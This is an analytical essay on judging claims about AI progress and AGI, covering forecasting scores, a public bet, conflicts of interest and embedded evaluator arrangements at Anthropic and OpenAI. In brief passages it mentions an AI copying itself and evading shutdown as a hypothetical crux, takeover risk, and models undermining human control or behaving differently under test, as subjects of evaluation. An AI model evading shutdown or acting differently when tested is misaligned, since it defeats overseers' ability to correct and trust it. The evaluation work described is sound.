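Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They used Epoch AI's capability index to compare the models in each paper with the best one available when the researchers ran the tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. They also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI"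 in general instead of particular models.

They imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, without a reasoning mode or web search. The abstract says that language models fail at diagnosis, a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor reasonably believes it.

The true gap may be smaller than the headline figure. Most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. They also don't know which findings would change with a better model, and write that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." The best model of 2026 might fail at some of the same diagnoses as GPT-4o mini, but a study of GPT-4o mini can't show whether it would.

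### Who gains from the word "AGI"

Some critics think the exaggeration is partly self-interested. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a "vague signifier" whose definitions mostly suit the financial interests of the organisations trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement. They argue that promises of AGI help technology companies attract private and public money while avoiding accountability and regulation.

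Their best evidence is Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, explains that the original 2019 deal covered the models OpenAI developed up to AGI, but not AGI itself. When Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023, the contract reportedly defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This definition has little to do with intelligence, since it would include a very profitable chess program but not a brilliant system that its makers gave away.

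Jensen Huang's statements also fit the argument, since his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies need. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang said, "I think we've achieved AGI," but added that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay worth that much. In the same interview he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

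When Huang again declared in September that AGI had arrived, he mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and would soon have 400,000 more. TechSpot (2026) comments that he "sounds like he's just trying to sell more Nvidia chips". It also reports that he described the AGI milestone as senseless on an earnings call and stressed that more computing power would bring more profit.

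But this argument can be used to explain almost any statement after the fact. Huang had commercial reasons both to announce AGI and to dismiss it as a goal. Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's models once AGI arrived, which gave it a reason to deny that AGI was near. Yet in March 2023 a team of its researchers called GPT-4 an early, incomplete version of AGI, and critics accused them of hype for commercial purposes. If a company's interest can explain both a claim and its opposite, knowing the interest doesn't help us predict what the company will say.

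Not all definitions of AGI suit the companies that sell AI. Google sells AI products, but Google DeepMind's 2026 framework sets a standard that few people would meet. Marcus, a leading critic of the industry, helped write the definition under which GPT-5 scored 57%.

Sceptics have interests too. Hanna and Bender recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, in their article, and anyone who has spent years calling language models a dead end risks some embarrassment if that proves wrong. Hassabis and LeCun were right when they mocked OpenAI's mistake, although they worked for its competitors.

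Geoffrey Hinton's views are harder to explain by self-interest. He left Google in 2023 and has no AI product to sell, but he also says that progress is fast. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of an October interview, reports his view that people may have only a year or two left to prepare. He wants companies to prove that their most advanced models are safe before releasing them, as drug makers must, and someone selling AI would be unlikely to propose that. Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that in November he told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than expected.

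The main speaker at that event, Paul Christiano, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His independence is less clear, because he had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as Wells (2026) notes in *Driverless*. Hanna and Bender would probably not accept Hinton as a counterexample either, since they consider fear of superintelligence part of the same myth. Their view may help explain why the idea spreads, but it is no longer an argument about who profits. Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists is a better reason to doubt his dates.

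### Why a motive is not a refutation

Probability theory makes it possible to say what a speaker's interest does to the value of a claim. Let *T* mean that the claim is true, *F* that it is false, and *S* that the speaker makes it. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(F \mid S)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid F)}$$

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after we hear it. They equal the odds before we hear it, multiplied by how many times more likely the speaker is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false.

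Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a new model meets some agreed definition of AGI. An independent tester would have a 90% chance of announcing that it does if this were true, and a 10% chance if it were false. If she announces it, our estimate should rise to 79%. A chief executive with chips to sell might have a 90% chance of announcing it either way, so his announcement should leave our estimate at 30%. Lowering the estimate would be a mistake, because he is no more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

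By the same reasoning, a statement that goes against the speaker's interest or reputation deserves extra weight. Marcus's praise for the Riemann proof is better evidence than the same praise from Anthropic would be. METR's criticisms of its own chart are credible for a similar reason.

Once people can examine the evidence, the speaker's motives matter much less. Apple and the family of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, helped to fund Bowman's work on underclaiming, but a reader who is suspicious of that funding can look up BERT's scores. Bloom didn't need to know anything about OpenAI's finances to see that Weil was wrong, because he could read the papers that GPT-5 had found. OpenAI had at least as much to gain from the May 2026 announcement, which was right. Its interest was a good reason to check both claims, but people could only learn which one was right by checking.

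A speaker's interest matters most when outsiders can't check a claim. For example, because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to rely partly on METR's judgment about how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and it helps that METR doesn't sell AI models. Brockman, the president of OpenAI, didn't define "AGI era", so nobody could check whether it had begun, and people who doubted that AGI was here had no reason to change their minds just because he felt that it was.

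## Methods for a candid and calibrated assessment

Researchers have tried several ways to get people to commit themselves before the evidence comes in, so that others can check claims like Brockman's. Some AI companies have also begun to let outsiders examine evidence that isn't public.

### Fixing the definition first

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes that people assess a definition of AGI before they use it to assess a system. The evaluator rates the definition low, partial or high on five criteria and gives a written reason for each rating:

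1. Could independent evaluators turn the definition into a test and agree on the result?
2. Does it require breadth, so that nobody can pass by choosing favourable tasks?
3. Does it state whether the system must set its own goals?
4. Does it specify the people or standard that the system has to match?
5. Do old results stay comparable when someone revises the test?

The evaluator doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide where definitions differ. Next, before applying a definition to a claim, the evaluator records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who may declare that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal that decision, and who may change the rules.

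Aguilera Briones tried this on the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim combines arguments common from 2023 to 2025 and is not a quotation.

| Definition of AGI | Test | Breadth | Goals | Standard | Stability | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
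| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
| Well-educated adult | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The claim sounds strong because it mentions a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same standard but require a system to match the adult in all ten abilities, while the claim covers only "many" tasks of the speaker's choice. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can judge whether the claim is true until the speaker chooses a definition and a set of tasks.

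The verdicts use evidence from 2024 and 2025. The "no" for learning efficiency relies on ARC-AGI-2, where the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%. By November 2026 the best model scored 95.8%, yet ARC Prize had still not declared that AGI had been achieved. By Chollet's standard, a low score can rule out AGI but no score can establish it, so the "high" rating for testability looks too generous. A second evaluator might have noticed this, but Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the rating alone. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows whether other people would give the same ratings, and it includes the rating rules so that they can try.

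Microsoft's contract with OpenAI shows why it matters who declares that a system is AGI. Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI would apparently make the initial decision. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Six months later they changed the terms again, so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. The public documents don't explain why. Since two companies with so much at stake revised their arrangement twice in seven years, it will probably be hard to find an arrangement that suits everybody. Fixing a definition in advance makes a claim checkable, but people who prefer another definition can still reject the verdict.

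### Probabilities with dates

A forecaster who says that something will "probably" happen "soon" can hardly be wrong. If she gives a probability and a date instead, anyone can score her once the date has passed. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, *pᵢ* is the probability the forecaster gave to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

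Suppose Maya and Tom answer the same three questions about the coming year. Suppose also that AI then completes 30% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and reaches a time horizon of 100 hours, but no large hospital replaces its radiologists.

| Event | Happened? | Maya | Squared error | Tom | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of freelance projects | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
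| 100-hour time horizon | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Hospital replaces radiologists | No | 30% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.64 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.11** | | **0.22** |

Tom was closer on two of the three questions, but his confident mistake about radiologists gave him the worse score. If a hospital had replaced its radiologists, he would have scored 0.02 and Maya 0.25. Three questions are therefore far too few to show who is the better forecaster.

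Squaring the errors gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. If Maya thinks an event has a 70% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, she has a 30% chance of the worst possible score, 1, so her expected score worsens to 0.30. Without squaring, the same exaggeration would improve her expected score from 0.42 to 0.30.

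Even a well-calibrated forecaster doesn't score 0. If exactly four of Cotra's five 80% forecasts for 2026 come true, and one of her five 20% forecasts, her probabilities will have matched how often the events happened, and her score will be 0.16. On the four AI results that later came true, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would score 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Those scores exaggerate how poorly both groups forecast, because any cautious forecaster would score badly on a list containing only events that happened.

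Forecasting scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, since anyone can score well by predicting near-certain events. The main limitation for general AI is that forecasts can take years to score. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2040 may have to wait until then for a score, and must specify in advance whose definition of AGI will be used to judge the forecast.

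### A bet on ten tasks

A bet adds a cost to being wrong. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced theirs in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. AI would have to:

1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
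2. answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
3. write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without making things up
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking with a non-expert
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
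8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
9. make paradigm-shifting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Let *p* be the probability that AI does at least eight. Brundage breaks even when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

$$2{,}000\,p = 20{,}000\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{20{,}000}{22{,}000} \approx 0.91$$

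At the odds offered, the bet makes sense for Marcus's opponent only if he is more than 91% confident that AI will succeed. We can infer much less about Marcus's own beliefs, because someone who thought AI had an 85% chance of success should also want his side of the bet. The announcement includes a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

Both men promise in a footnote to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the right to choose the charity. The 91% figure still holds if each would have given the same amount to charity anyway and cares about the choice in proportion to the money. But someone betting $20,000 that he was going to give away has less reason to be careful than someone betting his savings.

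Marcus and Brundage agree that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. A reader who commented on the announcement objected, as Forrester did, that the books, screenplays and discoveries demand more than AGI. Brundage needs AI to do at least one of these three, even if it does the other seven. If he were certain of those seven and treated the remaining three as independent, he would need to give each about a 55% chance to reach a 91% chance of winning. The bet is therefore a good test of Brundage's confidence, but it is a poor test of whether AGI has arrived because an AI that did only seven tasks might still be generally intelligent by most definitions.

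The bet has more than a year to run, and there seems to be no official tally of the ten tasks. The year's results favour Brundage most clearly on the mathematical task, since AI has already put very long proofs into Lean. After mathematicians discussed the wording, Marcus and Brundage clarified that AI should succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, using only theorems that formal libraries already contain or that need little extra reading. Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging for the video-game task, but those games are much simpler than most commercial games. AI's proofs of famous conjectures might count as discoveries, though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Alpöge's guidance on the Riemann hypothesis may also exceed the "little or no human involvement" that the task allows.

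Such questions will go to a panel of judges chosen by both men. The judges may count a task as feasible even if nobody has done it, provided it would take no more than about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This stops Marcus from winning just because no company tried to write a screenplay with AI. But the result may then depend on what the judges think AI could do.

### Working with opponents

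In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. Suppose a sceptic sees a 10% chance that, by 2030, testers will find an AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown. If they do, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe from 0.12% to 1%, which is still far below 20%. To be consistent, she must also lower it to about 0.02% if they don't, because her present estimate should equal the average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each is.

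Neither the sceptics nor the worried group moved much toward the other's view. The institute expected one of the best cruxes to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reports that the groups mainly disagreed about the long-term future and who had the burden of proof. Roughly, the sceptics wanted strong evidence before accepting that an unprecedented catastrophe was likely, while the worried group thought machines more capable than people were dangerous unless someone showed otherwise.

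The project was still useful because it made one popular explanation for the disagreement less likely, that each side hadn't heard the other's arguments. But the institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, and they may have been unusually hard to persuade. The project was also about catastrophe. People who disagree about what AI can do might find better cruxes, since tests can settle more of their questions within a few years.

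*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* looked for such questions at a two-day workshop in July 2025. The two teams were surprised to find no strong disagreement about the near future. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then helped them write a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. The table compares some of their shared expectations with the evidence as of late 2026.

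| What both sides expected in 2025 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly even ARC-AGI-3 | The best model scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Astra scores 72.6% on a test of computer use |
| AI will probably not discover new science independently by early 2029 | AI has settled several famous mathematical problems |
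| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Lifland and colleagues see a 35% to 65% chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 |

The expectation about science already looks too cautious, at least if mathematics counts as science. Two groups with opposite views of the long term had agreed on it, so agreement between opponents doesn't guarantee accuracy.

The last row suggests that the common ground is shrinking. In 2025 the *AI 2027* forecasters barely agreed that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029, and their median dates ranged from 2030 to 2035. If Narayanan and Kapoor haven't moved their dates as much, the two groups now have the near-term disagreement they couldn't find at the workshop, and events in 2027 will be a good test of it.

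In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also make the normal-technology view easier to test by accepting that it will have failed, or stopped being useful, if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They don't expect this, because they think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world. They predict that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Their co-authors expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. The two groups said they were working on measures that would show early which future was coming.

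### Rules for reporting results

Most people who report on AI will never make a bet or work with an opponent. They can still make their results much easier to interpret, first of all by giving a margin of error. If a test has *n* tasks and a model succeeds at a share *p* of them, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Claude Opus 5.5 completed 21.3% of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. If the projects are a fair sample of similar freelance work, its true success rate is probably between 16% and 26%. Astra's 20.8% is well within that range, while Opus 4.6's 4.2% is far below it. This margin covers only chance in which projects were selected, not biased judges or faulty questions.

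Testers should also keep some questions secret so that models can't memorise them. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find errors like those in FrontierMath. A reasonable compromise is to let independent experts inspect the secret questions and to publish old ones when new ones replace them.

When different harnesses give very different results, testers should publish them all, as ARC Prize does. They should also report the cost per success, which can be much higher than the cost per attempt. The Remote Labor Index let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, and the model succeeded at 15.8% of them. If it had always spent the full amount, each success would have cost about $950, almost five times the median price of hiring a professional. A client would also have to pay someone to check which projects had succeeded.

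Readers can judge an AI system's successes better when they also see its failures. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes AI's gold-medal performance in mathematics but notes that leading systems still fail at some seemingly simple tasks. It came out in February, months before Astra, so parts of it were out of date by the autumn. Careful reports by large groups take time to write, which is a disadvantage when models improve this fast.

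METR's assessment of Anthropic is a good example of how to report uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for the overall pace were nearer 1.3 or 3. It also explained why the estimate might fall to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models.

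Wording should also match the evidence. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said that this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

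The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would probably have imagined about 1.5 and would not have known Anthropic was unsure. The difference mattered because companies use thresholds to decide when to take more precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

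### Letting outsiders in

METR could make this comparison only because Anthropic had shown it the private report. Without such access, outsiders can't check what a company left out, but checking its reasoning can still help. In May, a METR review (2026) of Anthropic's February risk report found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

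In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, including company laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can make them remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material, and details of how it builds its models. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

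The comparison with bank examiners somewhat overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially, which is difficult when companies are the obvious source of money. METR took no payment for its acceleration assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has closer commercial ties. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

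OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September, and the company published its principles for outside assessors later that month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it would be harder to justify for a finding about a model's capabilities, which might be out of date by the time the public read it.

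The arrangements OpenAI announced in November have a narrower scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Review the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
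| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

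Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that nobody monitored part of a training run, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and the records don't show it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how this limits its conclusions. That is better than saying nothing, but readers would not learn what the engineer said.

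The four are there to study whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work, not to judge how close OpenAI is to general AI. Some of this work could still help people who measure progress. For example, if Transluce found that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, that would be a reason to doubt the model's other scores too.

METR's assessment of Anthropic bears more directly on progress, but it doesn't fairly test the October terms. The work began in August, and Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced later. It redacted extensively, saying the material could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps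 are.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, asked Anthropic in November for the unredacted report. Anthropic refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a company can show material to a committee in confidence without publishing it, and asked for a copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, the committee could ask its own experts whether the redacted evidence supports METR's estimate. The public would still have to trust someone, but not only METR and Anthropic.
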